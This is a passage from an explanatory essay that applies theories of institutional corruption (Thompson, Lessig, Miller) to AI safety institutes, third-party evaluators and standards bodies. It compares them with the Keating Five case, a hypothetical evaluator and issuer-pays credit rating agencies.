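# Institutional corruption without individual wrongdoing in AI oversight institutions

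## The bodies that check AI systems and what they depend on

Institutional corruption occurs when lawful arrangements that an organisation needs to do its work divert it from its purpose. Nobody has to take a bribe or act in bad faith. Political theorists developed the idea mainly to study legislatures, where candidates need donors, and other scholars have since applied it to medical research and finance. It applies to AI because the organisations that check AI systems for dangers need money, access to the systems, expert staff and political backing. They get much of this from the companies they check, or from governments that also want those companies to succeed.

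A need of this kind is a structural risk, meaning that it could bias judgement. Measurement is needed to show that it has done so, and showing that somebody broke a rule requires a different kind of proof.

Frontier developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several kinds of organisation check their work from outside. Governments run AI safety institutes, which test models and research their risks. Private and non-profit evaluators also test models, by agreement with the developer, and some US states have begun to license or designate such evaluators as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Standards bodies write technical documents defining a good test or a sound safety process.

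### State institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that all three are technical government bodies that work on the safety of advanced AI, leave other AI policy to other agencies, and have no regulatory powers. Their main activity is safety evaluation, which uses a set of tasks to test whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They also do research, draft guidelines and bring governments together. If an institute of this type finds that a model is dangerous, it has no power to stop the model's release.

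The British institute (UK AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security". Kyle (2025) explained in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. UK AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for most of its existence. In July 2026, a new government abolished the department (Privacy Laws & Business, *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, 2026). Ministers announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) that responsibility for the institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

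UK AISI is large for an institute of its kind. DSIT (2026) said in its last annual report that the institute had over 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 advanced models, and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. Its budget was £66 million in the financial year 2025/26, and DSIT (2025) planned £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to maintain current operations. An extra £120 million followed in October 2026, as part of the package set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute produces evaluation results, research papers, a report on trends in frontier AI, and Inspect, free software that other institutes and evaluators use to run their own tests.

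The American counterpart, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, is on its third name. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by the time Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* on 12 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the latest name does not narrow the remit. Under all three names, the centre has stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency of the Commerce Department.

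CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and it assesses foreign systems, recently including GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is also industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government and is responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. It is not improper for one agency to both test AI systems and guard against foreign regulation, but the two jobs can conflict when a test finds something that would strengthen the case for regulation.

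The centre is also small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Araujo and colleagues put its staff at around a dozen in 2024. It has no permanent director, and its relationship with the White House has recently become closer and less formal.

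The European AI Office, a part of the European Commission that opened in 2024, does some of the work of a safety institute, including evaluating general-purpose models, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, require access to the model for testing, order its withdrawal from the market, and impose fines. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG, found no other body in the network with regulatory powers. It put the Office's set-up funding at €46.5 million, which the Commission moved from existing budgets. Despite its legal powers, the Office was short of expertise. More than 104 days after the launch, it still had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist.

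### Private evaluators, IVOs and standards bodies

A third-party evaluator tests models that it did not build. The usual non-profit example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California. It is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can finish on its own, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. METR publishes reports on particular models and research on testing methods, and donations provide most of its funding. It has no legal power. If a developer declines to let METR test a model before release, METR can wait and test the public version.

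Commercial firms also do this work. In Britain, Apollo Research and Faculty AI have grown up around UK AISI, and in the United States Anthropic has joined with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe two ways outside evaluators come to test frontier models. The developer either opts in or commissions the test and pays for it. In both cases, they argue, the developer sets the terms. Although their paper is an argument for reform by people who work in evaluation, it is hard to see how a private body without legal powers could set terms that a developer did not accept.

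The independent verification organisation (IVO) is meant to give private evaluators a public standing. In the usual proposal, it is a licensed, independent body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets stated requirements and issues a finding, favourable or not. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to cover only one version of a system in one use, so that a major update would require a new review. A licensed IVO may still get no work. California's law of September 2026, for example, creates an official designation for IVOs but does not require developers to use one.

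Standards bodies are much older. At ISO and IEC, which work internationally, and CEN-CENELEC, which works in Europe, committees of experts agree on the text of technical standards. Many of these experts are employed by companies with a stake in the outcome. A standard is voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised standard under the AI Act is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Government agencies often supply the first text. NIST runs a consortium that outside organisations can join, and one of its six task groups is working on a "zero draft" (an early text for standards committees to build on) about the testing of AI systems, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

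### How a test before release works

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in a few weeks, and UK AISI wants to know how well the model can carry out cyberattacks.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models. Only legislation could change that. The institute therefore depends on developers to disclose that a model exists, give a rough release date, and consent to the test. Developers have mostly been willing. In a June 2026 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister attributed the institute's early access to its being "very well respected by developers", and some companies told CFG that they had chosen to work with UK AISI because it did the best work. This is to the institute's credit, but it also means that companies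 are choosing their tester and can choose differently later (access did in fact stop for 17 days in autumn 2026).

Once the developer has agreed, the testers need access to the model. The most basic access lets them send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer would. For a serious test of hacking ability, they will also want a version of the model with its safeguards off, because a refusal shows only that the safeguard worked, not what the model could have done. They may also want to read the model's written reasoning and learn how the developer trained the model and what the developer's own tests found. The developer controls all of this. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting what evaluators can learn about a model. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges, which should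 expand access considerably, though the developer would still have to grant it.

The testing window runs from when the model is finished enough to test until its release, and the developer controls both dates. Kalkar and colleagues describe some of the turnaround times developers demand as "razor-thin". The institute relies on its own staff to design a realistic break-in and its own computing power to run it repeatedly. A model that fails at a task in ten attempts may manage it in a thousand, so a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the testing budget was small. UK AISI has itself warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", in a briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

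People who can test frontier models are also scarce, and those who know best how to do it have often helped to build one. The AI Security Institute advertises on its website that its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it recruits them on lower salaries than private employers offer.

After the test runs, the testers send a draft report to the developer for comment. The developer can spot mistakes in the set-up that made the model look weaker or stronger than it is, and can ask the testers to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The testers need this knowledge, which nobody else has. But a developer that corrects an error can also ask for milder wording, and the testers may be inclined to agree because they will want access to its next model. The report could end up softer without anyone doing anything that looks like misconduct. Establishing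 whether this happens, and how often, would require evidence beyond the procedure itself.

The findings may then appear in a report by the institute or in a few paragraphs of the document that the developer issues with the model, or they may not be published at all. Whether a private evaluator can publish depends largely on its contract, and Kalkar and colleagues note that tensions over publication have already arisen around the new embedded evaluators. A state body also needs its own government's permission. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to ABC News, and in August 2026 Congress began to ask why. (The centre still does some work in public. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.) When results are not published, outsiders cannot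 tell whether the test was clean or alarming. Whatever the testers found, the developer decides whether to release the model, unless a regulator with powers like those of the European AI Office steps in.

### Who supplies what

Public funding frees an overseer from financial dependence on industry, but not from other kinds of dependence. UK AISI is funded by taxpayers but still needs developers' consent for every early test. The European AI Office can insist on access but has had to compete with other employers for specialists. Araujo and colleagues, summarising critics of the first institutes, describe the institutes' relations with industry as productively close but also as a possible threat to impartiality. Both the closeness and the threat result from the institutes' need for access.

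Some resources also come in forms that a budget line does not show. The British package of October 2026 includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and has no role in policing developers. The lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits to use AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If an overseer accepted credits on that scale, part of its working budget would come from the companies whose models it tests.

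The table shows who usually supplies each need. Several entries for IVOs are provisional because most of the laws are new and few IVOs are operating yet.

| Body | Money | Model access | Expert staff | Political backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | UK Treasury | Developers, by voluntary agreement | AI companies and universities | The Prime Minister's office |
| CAISSI | US federal budget, through NIST | Developers, by voluntary agreement | AI companies, universities and other parts of government | Commerce Department and White House |
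| European AI Office | EU budget | Developers, under legal duty | Commission officials and outside specialists | European Commission, with the AI Act behind it |
| METR | Mainly donors | Developers that opt in | AI companies, universities and other non-profits | No formal backer |
| Commercial evaluator | Usually the developer under test | The developer that commissions the test | AI companies, consultancies and universities | No formal backer |
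| IVO | Unsettled; the company under review, unless a law provides otherwise | The company under review | The same small pool of evaluators | The state that licenses or designates it |
| Standards body | Members' fees, sales of standards and some public money | Seldom needed | Committee members, whose employers pay for their time | Governments that refer to its standards in law |

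## Individual and institutional corruption, and how to tell them apart

An evaluator is not corrupt merely because it accepts early access to a model from the company it is testing, just as a politician is not corrupt merely for accepting a lawful campaign donation. Neither can do the job without what the other side offers. Theorists of institutional corruption try to say when such an arrangement becomes corrupt even though nobody has sold anything.

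### Thompson's distinction

Most of the theory goes back to Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard who studied the US Congress. Thompson (1993), in *Mediated Corruption*, described a form of political corruption that does not require officials to have a corrupt motive or anyone to receive an improper benefit. His 1995 book on congressional ethics contrasted this with individual corruption, of which bribery is the standard example. In individual corruption, an official with a corrupt motive gives an undeserved favour in exchange for personal gain. In institutional corruption, the gain is political, such as campaign money. The service to the donor is improper because of how the legislator provides it, and the donor may even deserve it. The institution's tendency to damage the democratic process connects the gain to the service, whatever the legislator's motive.

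*Two Concepts of Corruption* (Thompson, 2013) defines institutional corruption in terms that fit other organisations. An institution is corrupt in this sense if it gains something "directly useful to performing an institutional purpose" and regularly does something for the giver in return, in circumstances likely to weaken the procedures that protect its main purposes. Thompson thought this usually does more damage than bribery in advanced societies, because bribes there are mostly isolated acts. It also attracts less attention, since the people involved are often respectable officials trying to do their jobs.

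The current version is a three-part test. According to Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, corruption is more institutional than individual to the extent that:

- the official's gain is institutional more than personal;
- the advantage the official provides is access more than action;
- the connection between the two is a tendency to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures, whether or not anyone had an improper motive.

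An institutional gain is useful mainly in an official role, and the role either requires it or unavoidably produces it. The motive for seeking one can be just as self-interested as the motive for taking a bribe. Candidates want donations because they want to win, but elections depend on candidates wanting to win. A reformer can therefore simply forbid bribes, but forbidding campaign donations requires finding another source of money.

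Access means a better chance than others have to influence an official. Outside politics, Thompson's examples include companies that share offices with their auditors and research funders who put scientists on their advisory groups. He thinks the difference between access and action matters in practice because studies of Congress have found that big donors get access more reliably than they get votes.

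The test depends mostly on the connection, because a sound institution may also receive institutional gains and grant people access. Thompson says that whether the access is corrupt depends on how it is connected to the gain. Since all three elements come in degrees and in different combinations, he expects many real cases to be mixed.

### The Keating Five

Thompson built the theory on the case of Charles Keating, who controlled Lincoln Savings & Loan, a savings bank in Irvine, California. In 1987 a federal regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, was investigating mismanagement at Lincoln. That April, five senators who had received Keating's money met the board's officials to discuss the investigation. The senators were Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, Donald Riegle, John Glenn and John McCain. Regulators did not seize Lincoln until April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Ethics Panel Says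 Cranston Broke Rules in Keating Ties* (1991) put the expected cost to taxpayers at $2 billion.

Cranston had asked Keating for the most money, $994,000. Of this, $850,000 went to voter registration groups that Cranston had founded, and the rest went to his campaigns, his political action committee and the California Democratic Party. Some of the requests came very close in time to official acts. In September 1987 the board's new chairman, Danny Wall, agreed to postpone an inspection of Lincoln. Cranston's fund-raiser, Joy Jacobson, sent Cranston a press clipping about it with the advice "You should ask Keating for $250,000," and he did. Keating's lobbyist delivered the cheques in November, and at the same meeting Cranston agreed to contact a regulator on Keating's behalf. In January 1988 Keating offered more money and Cranston arranged for him to meet Wall. Another $500,000 arrived on 10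 February.

The legal commentator Stuart Taylor pointed out in *Thrift Thuggery* that a campaign contribution can be a bribe only if a prosecutor can prove a specific exchange. Keating's lobbyist, who had immunity and so no reason to lie, denied there had been one. The Senate Ethics Committee accepted this. Its resolution, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts* (1991), states that Cranston "violated no law or specific Senate rule", had no corrupt intent, and neither received nor meant to receive any personal financial benefit. The committee still reprimanded him because his fund-raising and his official activities "were substantially linked".

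On the first element of Thompson's test, Cranston's gain was institutional, since none of the money was for him. McCain's case is less clean. He had flown on Keating's plane while he was in the House of Representatives, and he did not pay Keating back until years later. A free flight is a personal gain. (The Senate committee said it had no jurisdiction over the flights.)

The advantage Keating received fits the 2018 wording less well. He did get access. According to the Los Angeles Times, the committee concluded from Jacobson's memos that she believed donors were owed "special attention and special access". But the senators also pressed a regulator for him, and DeConcini allegedly tried to negotiate on his behalf. "Service", the word Thompson used in 1995, describes this better than "access", so even the standard example of institutional corruption is somewhat mixed.

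The best evidence of a corrupt connection is the way Cranston ran his office. Jacobson was not on his Senate staff, yet she often sat in on meetings where he discussed legislation or regulation with potential contributors. Keating and his lobbyist called her when they could not reach the senator. Cranston never told her she was wrong about what contributors could expect. In an office run this way, people who give more are likely to get more help, even if the senator never thinks of the help as payment.

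Cranston argued in his defence that everyone did it. He asked his colleagues which of them had never taken a call from a contributor while leaving a stranger's call to the staff. Senator Warren Rudman, the committee's vice-chairman, answered, "Everybody doesn't do it", and said the finding rested on more than timing. Both men may have been partly right. If ordinary Senate practice favours donors, it has the tendency Thompson describes, and Cranston's office had it to an unusual degree. The committee admitted that no written standard covered senators who intervene for a contributor.

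The committee established that Cranston had breached the Senate's norms, but not that the donations had changed what the regulator did. Rudman told the Senate that the effect on the regulator was irrelevant to the finding.

### Lessig's definition and dependence corruption

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, adopted Thompson's idea and tried to generalize it to any institution. His 2013 definition is one long sentence, and each clause excludes some cases.

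Lessig's definition of institutional corruption begins with a "systemic and strategic influence". The influence is systemic if it is regular and predictable, and strategic if somebody uses it to divert the institution from its purpose. Laziness also makes organisations less effective, but it does not count because nobody is using it to do so. The influence is usually money, though Lessig says that ideology among judges could also qualify.

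For Lessig, the influence must be "legal, or even currently ethical", which separates it from bribery and fraud. "Currently" allows for the rules to change once people notice the problem. Thompson doubts that legality can be a strict condition, and takes Lessig to mean only that the corruption need not involve anything illegal or unethical.

Lessig's definition also requires that the influence "undermines the institution's effectiveness". It therefore depends on effects, whereas Thompson requires only conditions that tend to subvert procedures. For Lessig, the influence may divert the institution from its purpose, or may only weaken its ability to achieve that purpose, so that it goes wrong in some cases and not in others. For example, a court full of ideologues might still decide most contract disputes well. An institution with no purpose cannot be corrupt in this sense.

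The last clause covers trust, where trust matters to the institution's purpose. A public health agency, for example, needs people to believe its advice. An influence can corrupt such an agency by weakening the public's trust in it, or by removing the features that gave people good reason to trust it.

Lessig intends his definition to be morally neutral. Even the Mafia could be corrupted in his sense, and calling an influence corrupting does not settle whether anyone ought to stop it. *Institutional Corruptions* (Lessig, 2013), a working paper from earlier the same year, required the influence to weaken the institution "illegitimately", a word that the later definition drops.

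Lessig's main interest is a narrower idea, dependence corruption, in which a body has come to depend on someone other than those it is meant to depend on. He argues that under the US Constitution, Congress is meant to depend on the people alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* explains his argument in terms of two elections. In the first, a small group of funders decides which candidates have enough money to run. In the second, all citizens vote, but only on the candidates who got through the first. The two groups want different things, so a politician who needs both cannot depend on the people alone.

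Dependence is easy to establish because it shows in an institution's financial accounts. An investigator does not need evidence of a favour, or even of a conversation. Thompson concedes that this is a real advantage for anyone trying to reform campaign finance. His own test applies only after an official has both received and provided something, so it would miss an evaluator that has just signed a contract making one developer its only customer.

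Thompson points out that much influence involves no dependence. A lobbyist may travel and socialise with a politician, contribute nothing to the campaign, and still get more of a hearing than other citizens do. Newhouse's *Institutional Corruption* (2014) discusses a different objection, raised by the legal scholar Richard Hasen. Lessig's definition compares an institution's actual dependence with the desired dependence, but does not say whose desire counts. For Congress, there is at least a constitution to interpret. The British government set up its AI institute to work with developers by voluntary agreement, so the institute's dependence on them for access is, in a sense, what its founders intended. Read literally, Lessig's definition would not count that dependence as corruption, however much influence it gave the companies.

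### Rival theories

Thompson and Lessig agree that decent people can carry on a corrupt practice. The philosopher Seumas Miller mostly disagrees. On his account, an act is institutionally corrupt if it meets two conditions. First, it tends to undermine an institution's processes or purpose, or the character of someone with a role in it. Second, at least one person could have done otherwise, meaning that either the corrupter intended or foresaw the harm, or should have foreseen it, or the person corrupted could have avoided it.

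In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller gives an example of what he calls corrosion rather than corruption. A large court system's funding shrinks a little each year. Over decades the magistrates get less training and more cases, and their judgments get worse. Nobody notices, and nobody could do much about it. This might become corruption if the magistrates realised what was happening, could get more money, and chose to do nothing.

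This seems right about the courts. Thompson replies that his own cases are different, because campaign finance is doing harm now and the participants may well know about it. They carry on because they have reason to see the practice as a legitimate, if flawed, part of the process. He objects that Miller puts them in the same category as politicians who abuse their power for personal gain. But Miller requires only that someone should have foreseen the harm, and almost anyone who takes part in a widely criticised practice meets that condition. Thompson and Miller therefore disagree mostly about how much to blame the participants.

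Miller also objects to Thompson's distinction. He writes that police stations in parts of India work as little more than extortion agencies, with officers routinely taking bribes. Thompson's distinction makes this individual corruption because the gain is personal, even though it wrecks the institution. This is a fair complaint about the label, since Thompson sorts cases by the kind of gain and the kind of link, not by the amount of damage.

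Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti argue that officials are corrupt when they use the power of their office for an agenda that does not fit its mandate. Ferretti adds that institutional corruption always goes back to "the culpable corrupt behavior of individual agents". This works well for a senator who helps a man because he is a donor. But another senator might gladly help any large employer in the state, yet hear mainly from donors because donors get through on the phone. Each act of help fits the mandate, but the office as a whole favours people with money. Thompson leaves motive out of his test so that it covers people who act openly and reasonably believe they are doing their jobs.

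The democratic theorist Mark Warren defines corruption as duplicitous exclusion. In his view, democracies owe everyone affected by a decision a chance to influence it in proportion to their stake, and corruption occurs when people who profess to accept this norm violate it to the benefit of those they include. Thompson objects that this makes hypocrisy essential to corruption, even though many participants are sincere and much institutional corruption happens openly. The norm also fits some institutions poorly. Armies do not give soldiers a say in proportion to their stake in a battle, as Miller notes, and safety evaluators are not expected to decide their test results by vote.

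Newhouse argues that only fiduciaries, meaning bodies with a duty to act solely for someone else's purposes, can be institutionally corrupt. A bakery can switch from pies to candlesticks without wronging anyone, so it has no purpose it can be corrupted away from. A legislature isn't free to change its purpose in this way, because it uses the public's authority. Newhouse therefore holds that much of the existing research misapplies the term to frauds, companies that do harm, and organisations that are merely incompetent, though all of these may deserve study.

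Newhouse's argument matters for AI because evaluators differ in whom they owe loyalty to. A state institute plainly acts for the public. A consultancy that a developer hires to find faults before launch may owe its loyalty to the developer alone, and in that case a report that suits the developer betrays nobody. That changes if the consultancy also presents itself to the public as an independent check, or if a state licenses it as one. Miller objects that many people with institutional roles have no fiduciary duties, so the theory would leave them out. Thompson accepts part of Newhouse's argument and says theorists should stress the official's responsibility to citizens or members.

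Pierre-Yves Néron objects that the concept of institutional corruption is growing into a general theory of everything that goes wrong in institutions, and that it assumes institutions have fixed purposes. When a factory pollutes but keeps prices low, the pollution is a market failure, and calling it corruption adds nothing. Thompson agrees about the factory and says that his three-part test excludes it. He also agrees that purposes are contestable. His test refers to legitimate procedures for that reason, since an institution can settle its purposes only through some process, and a corrupt process would corrupt the purposes it produces.

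Newhouse had already spotted a problem with this move. Thompson wrote in his 2013 paper that procedures are legitimate only if they protect the institution's pursuit of its primary purposes, which means nobody can identify the legitimate procedures without first knowing the purposes. Thompson later gave a practical answer, that people usually agree on enough of the process to get started. He is probably right about testing bodies. Officials who disagree about whether an AI institute exists to protect the public or to help the industry can still agree that it should report its results as it found them.

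More recently, Mitchell (2024) argues in *On corrupt institutions* that an institution is corrupt when its rules are improperly motivated, much as an official is corrupt when acting improperly for private gain. On this view, it would matter a great deal who drafted an evaluator's access agreement and why.

### Who is responsible when nobody is guilty

*Institutional Corruption and the Rule of Law* (Gowder, 2014) separates two meanings of corruption. It can mean disloyalty, as when a police officer takes a bribe, and people respond to disloyalty with blame and punishment. It can also mean pollution, as when a drug warps an addict's character, and the right response to that is treatment. Gowder places Lessig's dependence corruption under pollution. For an institution, the equivalent of treatment is reform, which doesn't require finding someone with a corrupt motive to blame.

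Because reform needs people to carry it out, Thompson still holds individuals accountable for it. They may not be guilty of a corrupt exchange, but they can be at fault for making no effort to end the practice or limit the harm. Lessig similarly holds that members of Congress do wrong by not working to change the system that makes raising campaign money necessary, though not by raising the money itself.

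Miller finds this unstable. He argues that legislators cannot have a duty to change a system unless they know about it and about their own part in it. If they do know, they can also avoid taking part, and they share the blame for taking part as well as for failing to change the system. He concludes that they are jointly responsible, each for a small part of the damage.

This underrates how hard it is to stop alone. Thompson observes that a politician who gives up fund-raising, or stops giving big contributors special access, is less likely to win the next election, and the practice continues anyway. It makes more sense to assign responsibility according to people's power to change the terms. In AI testing, a junior tester has almost no such power. The director who signs the access agreement has some, as does the company that drafts it, and a government that could make access compulsory has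 the most. But the people with this power often gain from the existing arrangement, at least in Thompson's account of politics. He suggests independent bodies to name officials who fail to act.

### Capture, conflicts of interest, incompetence and underfunding

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the expense of the public. The term describes a result, which could come from bribery, lobbying, or a regulator's reliance on the industry for information. Institutional corruption can lead to capture, but it can also occur without it, for instance if the government funding a testing body would like good news about the country's own AI companies.

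An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest before starting a report on that developer, and still has one if the report is flawless. Rules on conflicts tell officials to avoid circumstances that have led to corruption in the past, which Thompson compares to practising abstinence. There is no single right limit on how many shares an evaluator may own, but once a legitimate process has set one, breaking it counts as corruption in itself.

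Incompetence involves no benefactor. If a badly designed test misses a dangerous ability, the developer may be pleased, but it gave nothing to bring this about. The direction of an evaluator's mistakes does not always distinguish incompetence from corruption, because honest errors can also lean one way. An evaluator short of computing power will tend to underestimate what models can do, which favours developers even if the evaluator owes them nothing.

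Underfunding, like the decline of Miller's courts, is not itself corruption, but it can lead to corruption. Suppose an institute cannot afford enough computing power and a developer offers to supply it. The shortage explains why the institute accepts, but whether the result is corrupt depends on the terms of the offer and what the developer gets in return.

### One evaluator, five versions

Calder is a hypothetical non-profit that tests AI models. A developer gives it access to a new model three weeks before release. Calder needs this early access for its findings to be useful in time. Before publishing, Calder sends the developer a draft, and the developer has five days to comment. Calder's lead author decides which comments to accept. The agreement covers only this model, and nobody has discussed the next one.

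Calder's gain is institutional, since early access is useful to people there only for testing. The developer's advantage is a private chance to influence the report's text, which the public does not get. This also has a good purpose, because the developer can spot real mistakes. So far nothing connects the gain to the advantage in a way that would tend to distort the report, but the agreement alone is enough to show a structural risk.

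Now suppose that the developer offers the lead author $50,000 to delete a paragraph about cyberattacks, and the author takes the money. This is a bribe because the gain is personal, the developer's advantage is a specific act, and a motive connects them. To prove it, an investigator needs evidence of the exchange. According to guidance from the International Anti-Corruption Resource Center, emails in which the parties discuss the deal can prove it directly, while an ambiguous payment, such as a contribution to a "social fund", makes proof difficult. The investigator doesn't have to show that the deleted paragraph was accurate, because the author sold the decision either way.

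Suppose instead that the developer makes no such offer but pays for the lead author's flights and hotel at a conference while the author is considering the developer's comments. The author enjoys the trip and meets engineers who explain things that will improve Calder's next test. The case is mixed because the gain is partly personal and partly institutional, and there is no sign of an exchange. Receipts and dates would establish the gift, and also a breach if Calder has a rule against accepting travel from companies it tests. If it has no such rule, an investigator would need something like the evidence against Cranston, a pattern in which benefits and favourable decisions repeatedly coincide.

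The example of institutional corruption differs from the original case only in what happens after publication. The developer now decides whether Calder will get the next model after seeing the final report, and the team that wrote the comments makes the decision. Nobody at the developer asks for a kinder report. The lead author corrects the factual errors and usually gives way on wording that is a matter of judgement, reasoning, perhaps correctly, that Calder can do more good with access than without it.

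To show the conditions, an investigator needs the agreement and an account of how the developer decides on access. To show that the conditions distort reports, someone would have to compare drafts with published versions over many tests, since a single softened sentence proves very little. They would also have to separate corrections of fact from changes of judgement and see whether the changes of judgement mostly favour the developer. Reports written when no renewal was pending would help as a comparison. Thompson would not insist on comparing drafts if similar conditions had subverted procedures elsewhere, but Lessig's definition requires an actual loss of effectiveness. Miller would ask whether the report's author should have seen the problem, and an emailed warning from a colleague would probably settle that. Newhouse would ask whether Calder had promised its independent judgement to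 the public or was only advising the developer.

In a final variation on the original case, the developer has signed a contract to give Calder early access to all its models for five years, with no right to withdraw because of anything Calder publishes. The developer still comments on drafts and catches mistakes, but the lead author can turn down a comment without putting the next test at risk. This arrangement is sound as long as the contract holds. However, a developer could comply with its wording and still deliver models late or in a less useful form. The best evidence that the arrangement works would be full, on-time access to the next model after a harsh report. Even then, somebody should check again in the fifth year, when renewal is close and the author once more has something to lose.

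## When the rated party chooses the rater: credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The largest agencies use an issuer-pays model, in which the borrower chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Kalkar and colleagues cite the agencies' failure before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning for AI, where developers often choose and pay their own evaluators. Economists have studied the agencies closely, partly because they can check the ratings against which bonds later default.

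### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

A credit rating is a grade for the risk that a borrower will fail to pay on time. On the scale used by Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, AAA is the safest grade and BBB is the lowest that counts as investment grade. Anything below that is speculative, or "junk". John Moody published the first corporate ratings in 1909, in a book that graded most of the listed railroad bonds, according to *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023).

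Moody's grades had no legal force at first, but regulators came to rely on ratings. Carrier Management (2013) recounts that in 1936 a US banking regulator stopped banks from holding bonds below investment grade. Rules for pension funds and insurers later depended on ratings too, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, created an official category of recognised agencies. This public role makes it easier to argue that an agency owes the public an honest grade, even when a private customer pays for it.

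Originally investors paid for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the organisations that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. There is a sensible case for charging issuers, since investors can use a published rating without paying for it, whereas an issuer with a good rating can borrow more cheaply and so has a reason to pay. But the issuer wants a high rating, which may not be an accurate one. In Thompson's terms the fee is an institutional gain, because the agency needs income to do its work.

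The arrangement was under most strain in the market for mortgage securities. To create one, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells the right to the repayments in layers called tranches. The junior tranches take the first losses, so the senior tranche can be safer than the average loan in the pool. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) applies the same method to a pool of other debts, which before 2008 were often mortgage securities. The senior tranche is safe only if the loans don't all go bad together, so its rating depends heavily on assumptions about how likely they are to default together.

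Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how banks got these ratings. A bank had free access to the agency's rating software, so it often knew the likely result before it applied. It then sent the agency an outline of the deal, and the two sides could argue over the assumptions. The bank could resize the tranches to get the rating it wanted, and the sale usually depended on a minimum grade. If they could not agree, the bank paid a small fee to end the contract and could try another agency.

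The agencies also depended on a few customers. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the SEC examined, 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. Losing one of them over a single strict rating could cost an agency many later fees.

### When it pays to inflate

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency that can choose to misreport. Half of all investments are good and never default, while the other half are bad and default with probability *p*. The agency judges an investment correctly with probability *e* and then proposes a rating. The issuer pays the fee *F* only if the rating is good, since a bad one would put buyers off.

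If the agency privately thinks an investment is bad but rates it good, it collects the fee and takes a risk. If the investment defaults, investors work out what happened and ignore the agency's ratings from then on, which costs it future profits worth *R*. An investment that looks bad to the agency really is bad with probability *e*, so it defaults with probability *e* × *p*. The agency therefore inflates the rating when

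*F* > *e* × *p* × *R*.

Suppose the agency is right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time, and its reputation is worth $3 million in future profits. Its expected loss from inflating a bad investment's rating is 0.9 × 0.2 × $3 million, or $540,000. If the fee is $500,000, the agency does better by being honest. If a housing boom then halves the default rate to 10%, the expected loss falls to $270,000, and the agency gains by inflating the rating for the same fee. A customer large enough to pay $1 million could have made inflating the rating profitable even before the boom.

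Bolton and colleagues assume that some investors take ratings at face value. The more of these investors there are, the more an issuer will pay for a good rating.

In the model the agency knowingly misreports, so the mechanism involves wrongdoing. Real cases can be less clear-cut. An analyst choosing between several defensible forecasts of house prices may settle on the one that lets the deal through, much as Calder's lead author gave way on wording.

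### When every agency is honest

Ratings can also become biased without any misreporting, through what economists call rating shopping. Suppose three agencies are honest, but each mistakenly passes a bad asset with probability 0.2. If their mistakes are independent, an issuer that takes a bad asset to all three gets at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, compared with 0.2 if it goes to only one. It then publishes the pass and does not disclose the other results.

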